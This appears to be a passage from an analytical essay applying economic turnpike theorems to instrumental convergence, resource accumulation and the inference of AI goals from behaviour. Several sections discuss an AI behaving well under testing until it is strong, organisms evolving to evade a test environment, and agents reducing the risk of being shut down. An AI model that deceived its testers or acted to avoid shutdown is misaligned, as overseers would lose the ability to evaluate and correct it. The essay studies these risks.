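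The horizon needed also depends on how close β is to a value at which the best action changes. When β is 0.9, the worker who doesn't care where they finish should move to the city if at least 3 periods are left. This minimum rises to 6 periods when β is 0.51 and 9 when it is 0.501. At exactly 0.5, moving and staying tie over an endless horizon, but over any finite horizon this worker should stay. Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, with some exceptions, every finite decision process has discount factors near which the required horizon grows without limit. They warn that a small error in β could matter a great deal to planners who set their horizons using a single estimate of it.

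Without discounting (β = 1), the theorem needs a further condition. Piunovskiy assumes that, as the horizon lengthens, one extra period eventually adds the same amount to the best total from every state. This fails for a ferry that earns 1 for each crossing between ports A and B but can also wait at A for a period and earn nothing. The ferry starts at A, and its owner gets an extra reward of 10 if it finishes there. If the number of periods is odd, the ferry has to wait once to finish at A. At β = 1, the timing of the wait doesn't change the total, so waiting in the first period is one of the best plans for every odd horizon. Yet a ferry that always waited at A would have the worst possible average earnings. At β = 0.9, the best plan is to wait in the last period.

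Kolokoltsov and Yang extend the theory to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They also distinguish between turnpikes for strategies, where agents follow the same rule, and turnpikes for states, where each state is about as likely for one agent as for another. If the result of each action is partly random, two agents can follow the same rule and still end up in different states.

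### A stock to grow or spend

A small model shows a different reason for agents to agree. An agent starts with one unit of a stock, which grows by a factor of g = 1.5 every period until the agent spends all of it on one of several projects. Project i pays v<sub>i</sub> for each unit spent, so spending on date t is worth

$$v_i\,(\beta g)^t$$

today. Each agent has its own values v<sub>i</sub> and chooses the project that pays it the most. But v<sub>i</sub> is the same at every date, so it cancels when the agent compares dates, and the best time to spend depends only on βg.

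At β = 0.9, βg is 1.35, so waiting ten periods is worth 20 times as much as spending at once. Every agent with at least one worthwhile project should therefore wait until the last date. If β falls to 0.6, βg is 0.9 and every such agent should spend at once, because waiting ten periods yields only 35 percent of the value of spending immediately. If βg is exactly 1, all dates are equally good. Like Radner's theorem, this result assumes that a larger final stock is always worth proportionally more. It also assumes that the agent runs no risk of losing the stock.

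If there is no last date and βg is above 1, the agent has no best plan, because waiting one more period is always better than spending now, but waiting forever yields nothing. Neustroev and colleagues allow rewards to grow without limit but assume that discounting eventually outweighs the growth. In this model, that requires βg to be below 1.

In Shapiro's theorem, agents can disregard a distant final reward because discounting makes it small compared with the running reward. In the grow-or-spend model with βg above 1, only the final payoff matters, and agents agree because the same growing stock is useful for every project. This second kind of agreement is much closer to instrumental convergence.

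### Adding rewards along the way

The agents in the basic model get nothing from the stock until they spend it. Suppose instead that each unit held for a period gives the agent a reward of r, which may be negative. An agent that values a forest, for example, might dislike every machine that takes up part of it. Let v be the payoff per unit from the agent's best project. If v is positive, waiting one more period is better than spending now when

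$$r + \beta g v > v, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > -(\beta g - 1)\,v .$$

With β = 0.9 and g = 1.5, the agent waits if r is above −0.35v and spends at once if r is below it. The condition is the same in every period, so a longer horizon doesn't change the agent's choice.

It matters that the dislike grows with the stock. If the agent instead loses a fixed 5v for each period it waits, regardless of the stock's size, it should spend at once when the horizon is ten periods but wait when the horizon is twenty. By then the stock is large enough to outweigh the total loss from waiting. Agents with many different running rewards can therefore still agree over a long enough horizon, provided the rewards stay limited while the stock keeps growing.

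To compare this with the power-seeking theorems, suppose that an agent can spend on any of three projects or decline to spend. We assign four rewards per unit, one to holding the stock and one to each project. If the rewards are 10, 5, 0 and −6, waiting is best in 18 of the 24 permutations, all except the six in which holding the stock has a reward of −6. If the rewards are 10, −4, −5 and −6, waiting is best in only 6 permutations, because the reward for holding the stock is too low in the other 18. Waiting is therefore not best for "most" reward functions in Turner and colleagues' sense, which requires it to be best in at least half of the permutations for every set of rewards.

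Faster growth can restore unanimity. If g were 1.8, an agent would wait as long as r was above −0.62v, and waiting would be best in all 48 permutations. How much an agent must dislike accumulation before giving it up therefore depends on how productive accumulation is.

Under these permutations, spending twice as much on a project still pays twice as much. This need not hold in Turner and colleagues' theorems, which treat every outcome as a separate state with its own reward, so an agent may prefer 10 paperclips to 15. Suppose an agent can put its whole stock into one of three projects now, or wait one period and then do the same, and cares only about the final outcome. There are six outcomes, three for each date, so if their rewards are all different, waiting is best in exactly half of the permutations of those rewards, whether the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 or 15. Growth matters only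 if it adds options. If the larger stock also made a fourth project affordable, waiting would be best in four-sevenths of the permutations, and if it made 27 projects affordable in all, waiting would be best in 90 percent.

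## Whether any bundle of resources serves every goal

In the grow-or-spend model, a single stock can be used for every project, so agents never have to decide what to hold. The planner in Radner's economy has to choose a mix of goods, and for most of a long horizon the best mix is close to the von Neumann ray. A close analogy with AI agents needs a similar mix of resources that they would hold whatever their goals.

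The ray is neutral between targets because technology alone sets its proportions and each planner can turn a balanced stock into their own target at the end. It is therefore neutral only if the goods help to reproduce one another and the economy can turn them into whatever the planner wants, and either condition can fail.

### When the ray is not neutral

Suppose that a tonne of metal yields 1.5 tonnes of metal next period, a tonne of timber yields 1.1 tonnes of timber, and neither process uses the other good. Each good then has its own ray. A hundred tonnes of each would grow in ten periods to about 5,770 tonnes of metal and 259 of timber, but the metal would be useless to a planner who wants only timber. However long the horizon, this planner and one who wants only metal would have no reason to accumulate the same good.

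Von Neumann excluded such economies by assuming that every process uses or makes some of every good. In 1956 John Kemeny, Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson replaced this with a weaker assumption, under which an economy can have several growth factors. *Solutions to the Decomposable von Neumann Model* (Weil, 1970) gives a method for finding all the solutions by breaking the economy into its parts.

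A bundle can also fail to serve every goal when one good is needed to produce another but not the reverse. Suppose that producing 1.1 tonnes of timber takes a tonne of growing timber and 0.1 tonnes of metal for saws. A planner who wants metal can ignore the trees, but one who wants timber needs a little metal and has to keep the trees growing from the first period, because metal cannot replace a tree felled too early. An economy can switch to making paintings at the last minute, since it can make them from its general stocks, but this doesn't work for timber in this example, or for a coral reef or a living species. An agent that wants one of these has to protect it from the start, and if accumulation threatens it, this agent will act differently from the others long before the end.

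Several rays can also tie for the fastest growth. If timber grew by a factor of 1.5 as well, every mix of the two goods would grow equally fast. Panek's *Gospodarka Gale’a z wieloma magistralami. „Silny” i „bardzo silny” efekt magistrali* proves turnpike theorems for a bundle of rays. Panek's *Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy* (2020) lets the technology change over time and singles out a "peak" ray, on which the economy can keep growing at the highest rate. Under some conditions on prices, an optimal plan that reaches the peak ray stays close to the bundle until the last period.

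But this theorem allows little variation in targets. The planner must value the final goods at the turnpike's prices, or have a utility function that matches those prices along the peak ray. The theorem does not cover a planner who wants only timber if the peak ray also contains metal.

Land is different because an economy can't produce more of it. Once land is scarce, it limits growth and so weakens the shared reason to wait. Planners may also disagree about how to use it. A planner who wants an old forest must set land aside early because the forest takes a century to grow. If trees grew overnight, this planner could use the land for factories until the last day. Once the land is set aside, the planner will value another hectare differently from a planner who wants machines.

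### Fisher's separation theorem

Agents can also agree on what to accumulate because they can trade. The economist Irving Fisher developed this argument in 1907 and 1930. Suppose that an agent can buy and sell everything at prices it can't influence. Let Y be the set of bundles it could produce or own, and p the list of prices. It should then solve two problems, one after the other:

$$w = \max_{y \in Y}\; p\cdot y, \qquad\text{then}\qquad \max_x\; U(x)\ \text{ with }\ p\cdot x \le w .$$

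The utility function U does not appear in the first problem. An agent with more wealth w can afford everything it could before and more, so it should maximize wealth regardless of what it wants to buy, a result known as *Fisher's separation theorem*.

Fisher was mainly interested in the timing of consumption. Puu and Ruiz explain in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that his argument requires a single rate of interest. Suppose a project costs 100 dollars now and pays 108 next year. If everyone can borrow and lend at 5 percent, everyone should invest, even someone who wants to spend the money today, because they can borrow 102.86 dollars against the payment. If borrowing costs 10 percent, that person can borrow only 98.18 dollars and should not invest, while someone happy to wait still should.

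The theorem also weakens when agents want different goods. Suppose an agent can afford either a data centre that supplies 120 hours of computing or a forest that supplies 100 tonnes of timber. An hour of computing and a tonne of timber each sell for a dollar. An agent that wants computing should buy the data centre, and so should an agent that wants timber, because it can sell the computing and buy 120 tonnes of timber.

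If the costs of selling the computing and buying timber take 10 percent of the proceeds, the timber agent still ends with 108 tonnes. If they take 20 percent, it ends with 96 and should buy the forest instead. The two agents agree only if these costs are less than a sixth of the proceeds.

If there is no market for timber, the timber agent has to own the forest, however valuable the data centre is. Markets for risk are often missing too. An agent may want timber most in a year when fires destroy forests, but find no one who will sell it insurance. Geanakoplos and colleagues, in *Generic inefficiency of stock market equilibrium*, note that complete markets equalize agents' rates of substitution. With incomplete markets and at least two goods, agents generally differ in how much they value extra income in one circumstance relative to another. They can then disagree about which investment is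 worth most, so maximizing wealth no longer means following a single plan.

Suppose the timber agent is so large that the price of computing falls steadily as it sells more, reaching 80 cents if it sells all 120 hours. Selling them all would then earn it 96 dollars, and it would do better with the forest. If it can buy parts of both assets, it does best by putting 42 percent of its money into the data centre and the rest into the forest, which gives it 104 tonnes of timber in all. The agent that wants computing still puts all its money into the data centre.

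This makes the market route weakest for the most powerful agents. An AI system that controlled a large part of the economy would move many prices, and one that controlled everything would have nobody to trade with and have to rely on technology alone. A powerful system might also choose not to trade. Arbital argues that we should not expect a paperclip maker to converge on trade if it could get more paperclips by ignoring property rights. Fisher's theorem therefore applies best to small agents that exist among many others and pay for what they use.

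### Two tests for the usual candidates

Discussions of AI often name money, computing power, energy, chips, robots, knowledge and security as things that almost any agent would want. For each of them, we can ask whether it helps to produce more of itself and the others, and whether an agent can convert it into many different ends. These questions correspond to the two conditions for a neutral ray.

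| Candidate | Helps to produce more? | Converts into many ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only by buying things that do | Into anything for sale |
| Computing power | Yes, by running robots and design work | Into anything that needs calculation |
| Energy | Yes, in every process | Into most physical work, given materials |
| Chips | Yes, as parts of computers, robots and machines | Mostly into computing |
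| Robots | Yes, including more robots | Into most manual work |
| Knowledge | Yes, and using it does not use it up | Widely if general, hardly at all if specialized |
| Security | No, but it prevents losses | No, but it protects things that do |

Money does well on both questions if markets work and fails both otherwise. Security does badly on both as they are currently posed, but agents with many different goals would give up resources for it. Suppose stocks grow by a factor of 1.5 a period but thieves take a tenth of them, leaving a factor of 1.35. If guards use up 4 percent of the stocks and stop all the theft, the factor rises to 1.44, so they are worth hiring whether the owner wants machines or fuel.

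None of the other candidates is enough by itself. An agent with robots but no electricity, or electricity but nothing to run on it, is like an economy with steel but no coal. The closest equivalent to a ray would be a mix of these resources, and what an agent should acquire next would depend on which of them was in shortest supply.

Arbital points out that "acquire resources" is a stronger candidate for a convergent strategy than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", because the narrower strategy is more likely to have a better alternative. But the broad description gives an observer little idea of what the agent will collect. A von Neumann ray gives the exact proportions of goods, though only for a known technology.

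### Estimates of a ray for an automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has calculated such proportions for an economy in which AI systems and robots do all the work. His post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses American data on what each of 398 sectors buys from the others and how much capital it needs. Binder adds a sector that makes robots and one that sells computing, and finds the mix of goods that grows fastest when the economy reinvests everything. If every sector supplies every other, directly or through a chain of suppliers, a standard theorem about matrices guarantees that there is only one such mix and that it includes some of every good.

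After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, he finds that this economy could double in about 1.2 years with factories running at emergency rates. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a headline figure of output doubling roughly every year. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. By comparison, it reports that the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

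Computing matters less to the mix than one might expect. Under Part 1's central assumptions, a server can replace more than a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week. A 30,000-dollar robot that replaces labour worth 260,000 dollars a year pays for itself in about six weeks. Replacing free labour with robots and computing at these prices lowers the maximum growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. However, the amount of computing needed to match a person is very uncertain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

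Energy is a tighter limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares sectors by *payback time*, meaning how long a sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to build it. With present technology, the payback time is about 30 days for electricity, 29 for machine tools and 10 for computing. If the economy runs on solar power instead of fossil fuels, electricity's payback time rises to 19 months, and the economy's maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. The 1.15 rate is for factories running at emergency rates and leaves out capital used only to serve human workers, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.56 in Part 1. Free energy would raise the 1.15 rate to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

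Other inputs might be scarcer in practice. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip production could limit growth because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital required, but he allowed that a shortage within a larger sector might not show in his data. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times present output. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Copper would become a problem later. Part 1 estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, miners would mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today, and would need over three times as much capital per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical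 uses.

A list of scarce inputs therefore goes out of date. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers cheaper, shorter-lived capital and production methods from earlier decades, both of which would raise the maximum growth rate. An agent that knew a better way to store electricity would also have a different ray from one that did not, even if both aimed to make paperclips.

The calculations do not test whether the planner's goal matters. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* relies on the turnpike theorem for that, and its computation requires the economy to end in the fastest-growing mix, so convergence to that mix is partly assumed. The computation also holds human consumption at its present level, which an agent with other goals might not do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's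 analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Another commenter on Part 1 asked why output would keep doubling if people did not want that many cars. Someone replied, suggesting arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit a religion or ideology, neither of which has a natural limit. An agent without a goal of this kind has no use for a faster-growing stock once it has enough, as with the shipowner who wants only forty ships.

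### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed to compare citizens' shares without judging their aims by counting only *primary goods*, which he supposed any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. These goods include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

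Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods do not serve all plans of life equally well. They are more useful to people with individual projects than to people whose idea of a good life requires a whole society organized around a shared aim. In the same year, Adina Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who believes that wealth above a moderate level gets in the way of a good life.

Rawls had already said that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) he added that wealth need not be private, since churches and other associations also need resources. He did not claim that every way of life would do equally well in a just society. By 1982, in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", he had also based the list of primary goods on what citizens need as free and equal people who cooperate fairly and can form and revise their own aims, whether or not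 a survey would find that everybody wants them.

The new definition meets Nagel's objection by narrowing the claim from all rational agents to citizens of a certain kind of society. Someone predicting the behaviour of an AI system with unknown goals can't narrow the claim in the same way without first giving a reason to think the system's goals fall within the narrower class.

Amartya Sen objected in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk may need much more money than others to get around. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. Rawls replied that his theory begins with citizens whose abilities lie within a normal range, and that legislators can provide medical care to those who fall below it through illness or accident. He also thought a public standard of justice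 should not require information that a government could not realistically collect.

Sen's point is a serious problem for measuring equality but a smaller one for predicting what agents will seek. In the basic grow-or-spend model, an agent that gets half as much from each unit of stock does so at every date, so it waits as long as the others before spending. Schwartz's socialist is a harder case for convergence because more wealth makes this person's goal harder to reach.

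## What behaviour during accumulation reveals about goals

If agents with many different goals gather the same resources, an observer learns little about an agent's goals by watching it gather them. Behaviour is evidence for one goal only if other goals would have made that behaviour less likely, so the better the instrumental convergence thesis predicts what an agent does, the less its behaviour reveals about its goals.

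Suppose that a planner in the steel and coal economy wants to end with either only steel or only coal, and an observer doesn't know which. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the observer has seen some data D:

$$\frac{P(\text{steel}\mid D)}{P(\text{coal}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{steel})}{P(\text{coal})}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{steel})}{P(D\mid \text{coal})} .$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 10, the observer's odds in favour of steel increase tenfold. If both planners would have behaved the same way, it is 1 and the odds don't change.

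### Warning time

The two planners' shares of steel differ by 100 percentage points at the end and by a third as much with each period further back, so the gap k periods before the end is 100/3<sup>k</sup> points. Suppose the observer initially considers the two planners equally likely and measures the share once a period, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one point. The table shows how much the observer typically knows by each date, even after a thousand periods of measurement.

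| Periods before the end | Gap between the planners (points) | Median likelihood ratio for the true target, all data so far | Median probability of the true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.000002 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 4 | 1.23 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 2,200 | over 99.9% |

The early measurements add almost nothing, because the gap shrinks too fast as we go back in time. The observer learns the target in about the last four periods, whether the plan covers ten periods or a thousand. If the measurement error is ε points, the gap is larger than the error only when

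$$k < \frac{\ln(100/\varepsilon)}{\ln 3} .$$

The horizon does not appear in this formula. More precise measurement adds little warning. Cutting the error to a tenth of a point adds about two periods, and gaining ten periods would require measurements 59,000 times as precise.

Meanwhile, the planner's stocks keep growing. In a thirty-period plan, they are about 590,000 times their initial size when four periods remain, not counting anything the planner discarded at the start. If the plan is longer, the observer faces a much larger economy without getting any more warning.

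In the machine and fuel economy, the observer gets even less warning. The two planners act identically until the last step, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and no instrument could tell them apart before then.

### A machine of unknown purpose

The same measurements can be strong evidence that there is a planner. Suppose steel's share of an economy without a planner is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. A reading within one point of 50 percent would occur about 2 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a planner on the turnpike. One such reading multiplies the odds in favour of a planner by about 34, but it doesn't change the odds that the planner's goal is steel rather than coal.

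Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point on Arbital with the example of a traveller who finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell whether its builders wanted to make cars or computers. But an efficient way to move energy would be useful for many goals, and ordinary geology would hardly ever produce superconducting cables, so the traveller can infer that intelligent beings built it for some purpose.

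Arbital adds that strategies become more similar as agents become more capable. Two strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, because the weak ones have their own quirks. If this holds in general, observers will find it hardest to tell the most capable agents apart.

### The treacherous turn

In 2014 Bostrom made a related argument about testing AI systems. Suppose developers keep a system in a restricted environment and release it only if it acts friendly and cooperative there. Good behaviour in the test would serve both a friendly system and an unfriendly one, because release would help either pursue its goals. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly system would therefore behave well until it was strong enough for human opposition not to matter, and only then reveal its real goals. Bostrom called this change a *treacherous turn*.

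The likelihood ratio is again close to 1 until late, but for a different reason. The steel planner would hold the same stocks if nobody were watching, whereas Bostrom's system behaves well because people are watching. That system changes course once it has enough power, which need not happen at a fixed time before a deadline. Better measurement reveals the steel planner's goal earlier, but it may not help against a system that knows what the observer is measuring.

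In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) reports that some people consider a treacherous turn unrealistic even for a machine superintelligence, and he gives an example from about twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose again. Because the inputs in the test environment never changed, the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating there.

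Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. Some organisms responded by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

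These organisms had no plans or distant goals, so the episode shows that selection on test results can produce misleading behaviour without intent to mislead. It is only weak evidence that an AI system would plan a treacherous turn.

### Copying a rival's strategy

If the best way to accumulate hardly depends on the target, agents with one target can also copy how agents with another accumulate. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano named a version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence.

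In the steel and coal economy, a planner that wants coal can copy the stocks of one that wants steel for most of the plan with little loss. If it copies them exactly until four periods before the end and then pursues its own target, it ends with 2.4 percent less coal than it could have had. If it copies them until one period before the end, it ends with half the coal it could have had.

The assumption is less plausible when the humans also care about what happens while they accumulate resources. Christiano accepted that people might care less about the distant future than an AI system does, but he expected this to give the system only a one-time advantage. But the advantage keeps growing if people must consume in every period. If a group eats 5 percent of its stocks each period and otherwise grows as fast as a rival that eats nothing, it has 21 percent as much as the rival after thirty periods.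 One critic pointed out that people may not understand a more capable system's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano also worried that some people would mistakenly hand their resources to an unaligned system.

### Recovering rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its actions. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked a question of this kind in 1964, and Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that it has no unique answer. For example, a reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Russell published one of the earliest methods in 2000. It picks the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

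Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much remains unknown. Their agents choose better actions more often but try every action sometimes, so the frequencies reveal how strongly an agent favours one action over another. Even if the observer knows these frequencies perfectly, they can pick any value v(s) for each state and find a reward function that fits:

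$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \beta\,\mathbb E\big[v(s')\big] .$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, s′ is the next state, β is the discount factor, and λ measures how random the agent's choices are. An observer can't tell from the behaviour how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from the states it leads to.

Suppose an agent with a small stock can expand it or leave it alone, and a large stock stays large. With β = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent expands the stock 90 percent of the time. The table lists three agents that fit this observation and what each would do if β fell to 0.5.

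| Immediate reward for expanding, compared with leaving the stock alone | Extra value of having the large stock, at β = 0.9 | Expands at β = 0.9 | Expands at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 2.4 | 90% | 76% |
| −6.8 | 10 | 90% | 3% |

The first agent likes expanding for its own sake, while the third dislikes it but tolerates it for what the large stock will bring later. An observer can't tell them apart by watching them only at β = 0.9, but can by also watching them at a second discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that observations under two discount factors, or in two different environments, identify the reward function up to a constant, as long as the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects.

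When a plan has a final date, an observer can recover the running reward if it doesn't change over time and the agent can reach a wide enough variety of states, but only if the observer already knows the final reward. An observer watching an agent on a turnpike doesn't know the final reward.

Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The steel and coal economy is an extreme case. An observer who measured the planner's stocks perfectly could work out the target at any date, because the distance from a 50 percent share triples every period until the end. But any measurement error triples too, so an error of 0.001 points ten periods before the end puts the inferred target off by 59 points.

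How much the missing information matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the reward functions that a learning method could not tell apart even with unlimited data. If all the functions in a group have the same best policy, an observer who only wants to find that policy can use any of them. Similarly, an observer can forecast next year's steel production on the turnpike without knowing the planner's target, but needs to know the target to predict what the planner will do at the end.

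Economists have studied the same problem in growth models. Kurz (1969), in *On the Inverse Optimal Problem*, asked which utility functions could make a given savings function optimal. Chang (1988), in *The Inverse Optimal Problem*, solved a version with random shocks and showed that such a utility function exists for a wide class of economies, provided that the savings function rises steeply at first and eventually flattens out. Boldrin and Montrucchio showed that any smooth policy is optimal for some growth problem. Mitra and Sorger (1999), in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, extended this result to policies with kinks if their slopes stay within some limit. Observing an agent's savings therefore rules out few objectives unless the observer knows something else about the agent, such as its discount factor.

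### Choices that separate agents early

Agents on the same turnpike can still reveal their goals through other choices, most clearly those about consumption. The wheat eater and the rice eater divide their seed 80:20 and 20:80 from the first planting, so an observer who can measure the split to within one percentage point can identify them at once.

Risky choices can reveal more than consumption alone. *Utility theory front to back* (Cox, Hobson and Obłój, 2011) considers an agent that always spends a fixed proportion of its wealth. Without uncertainty, this pattern fits infinitely many utility functions. Under some, the agent would become more willing to accept a bet of a given size as its wealth rose, and under others less willing. The spending shows how the agent spreads its wealth over time, but not how it compares being rich with being poor. If the agent also chooses how much to put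 into a risky asset, an observer can deduce important features of its attitude to risk from its spending and investment together.

An observer who can change the agent's circumstances can learn still more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can place an agent in any environment needs only a few environments to distinguish reward functions that can't be distinguished in a single one. In the steel and coal example, the observer could announce that the economy will close in one period. The planner who wants steel would then need two-thirds of its stocks in steel, while the planner who wants coal would need only one-third in steel. This works only if the planner believes the announcement, and a planner who suspects a test might keep an equal mix.

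Offers can work in the same way, but only if the observer chooses the right delivery date. Early in a plan, both planners in the machine and fuel economy put the same relative value on machines and fuel, so they would give the same answer to an offer to swap one for the other now. If they could choose between machines and fuel for delivery on the last day, one would choose machines and the other fuel. A hypothetical offer is less reliable than a real one, because the agent loses nothing by giving a wrong answer.

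How an agent treats others may also reveal its goals, especially when treating them well uses up a lot of resources. If an agent gives up 5 units of resources to spare a forest, it may value the forest at 5 units or more. But an agent that cares nothing for forests would also spare it if people would reward it with trust worth 20 units. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on LessWrong, similarly notes that a weak agent may seem to care about others because cooperation and trade benefit it, and may stop once it can take what it wants by force. An observer therefore learns more from how an agent treats those who have nothing to offer it and can't resist, provided it doesn't expect anyone else to find out.

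### Accumulation by agents with good aims

A likelihood ratio near 1 also means that accumulation is little evidence of bad aims. Arbital's examples of agents that would want more matter and energy include superintelligences that want to build happy civilizations, since more resources would allow slightly larger civilizations and longer lives. Suppose an observer thinks 10 percent of AI systems have harmful goals. If systems with good and harmful goals are equally likely to gather resources, then after watching a system gather them, the observer should still think there is a 10 percent chance that its goals are harmful.

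The ratio would differ from 1 if some systems with good aims did not gather resources, perhaps because their designers had taught them to ask permission first. If half of the systems with good aims and all of those with harmful aims gathered resources, seeing a system do so would raise the probability that its aims were harmful from 10 to 18 percent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the concern, which they trace to Omohundro, Bostrom and others, that a system with harmless goals may cause serious harm as a side effect of pursuing them. For example, during accumulation, two planners who need a forest's land for factories will clear it at the same time, even if one intends to build hospitals at the end and the other weapons.

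## Which assumptions AI agents may break

The planners in Radner's theorem and its successors always want larger final stocks. Nobody takes their stocks away, they know what their technology can do, and they carry out the best plan. An AI agent may differ from them in each of these ways. Some of these differences would make agents with different goals act differently, while others would leave them acting alike but give them all a reason to stop accumulating.

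### Goals with a limit

Radner's proof relies on homogeneous preferences to show that a planner who strays from the ray for long ends with a lower score. Theorems about consumption along the way don't need this assumption, but recent theorems about final stocks still use it. For example, Panek's theorem in Economics and Business Review (2023) allows changing technology and several rays but requires a homogeneous utility function.

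For many tasks that people give AI agents, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug, more resources add nothing once the task is done. In the grow-or-spend model, with g = 1.5 and β = 0.9, suppose an agent needs only ten times its initial stock. It has 7.6 times that stock after five periods and 11.4 times after six. It then spends, because waiting longer would only delay the payoff.

A larger target postpones this moment, but not by much. An agent that wants 1,000 times its initial stock spends after 17 periods, and one that wants a million times its initial stock spends after 34. All three agents do the same thing for the first six periods. A limit on the goal therefore leaves early behaviour unchanged if the target is large compared with what the agent already has, but an agent that starts with enough to meet its target has no reason to accumulate.

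Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might still use extra resources to check its count. Suppose that each unit of stock halves the chance of a mistake, so one unit leaves a 50 percent chance. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the agent stops accumulating after three periods, when it has 3.4 units and a 10 percent chance of a mistake. With β = 0.999, it stops after six periods, when the chance is 0.04 percent. Only an agent that doesn't discount would keep accumulating forever.

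Every turnpike theorem also assumes a long horizon, which an AI agent with a deadline may not have. In the invented economy where each switch of proportions destroyed a fifth of all stocks, the detour to faster growth was worthwhile only in plans longer than about ten years. An agent that must file a report within the hour has little time to build anything first.

Designers may also penalise an agent for side effects. A penalty proportional to the stock preserves homogeneity, so if waiting is worthwhile once despite the penalty, it always is. If the penalty grows faster than the stock, the agent eventually stops waiting and spends. Suppose a unit of stock is worth 1 when spent, and the penalty for holding K units for a period is 0.01K². Before the penalty, the agent gains 0.35K by waiting another period, so it waits only while K is below 35. If it starts with one unit, it spends after nine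 periods.

AI agents may or may not have limited goals. Giving an agent a limited task doesn't guarantee that its goal will be limited, since a trained system need not pursue the reward its developers used to train it. An agent may also have several goals, as Thorstad emphasizes, and some may be limited while others aren't.

### Stocks that an agent can lose

Radner compares the best plan with one that certainly reaches the final date. Suppose instead that in each period an agent loses everything with probability h. Waiting another period is then worthwhile only if

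$$\beta g(1-h) > 1 ,$$

which in the example means that h must be below about 26 percent. At h = 10 percent, an agent that plans to wait ten periods has only a 35 percent chance of keeping its stock, but waiting is still worth seven times as much as spending at once. At 30 percent, every agent should spend immediately. The value of an agent's favourite project again cancels out, so agents with different projects still agree on what to do.

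Agents with different attitudes to risk may disagree about whether to wait. An agent whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its stock should wait only if h is below about 9 percent. At h = 15 percent, this agent spends at once, while an agent that values every unit equally waits.

For an AI system, h might include the chance that its developers shut it down or take back what it controls. If this chance is 1 in 12 each month, the stock must grow by more than 9 percent a month to make waiting worthwhile, even without discounting. An economy that doubles every year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for full automation, grows by only 6 percent a month. h would be lower if the system expected a successor to use the same resources for the same goal.

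Agents also have a reason to reduce h. In the ten-period example, reducing it from 10 to 5 percent raises the value of waiting from 7 times the value of spending immediately to 12 times. As with guards against theft, an agent would therefore give up some of its stock to lower the risk, but only if the reduction is large enough to justify the loss. Resisting shutdown might raise the risk instead.

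### Increasing returns

Proofs by value loss need prices at which the turnpike is the most profitable way to run the economy. Such prices may not exist with increasing returns. For example, a chip factory at a tenth of its normal size might produce no chips.

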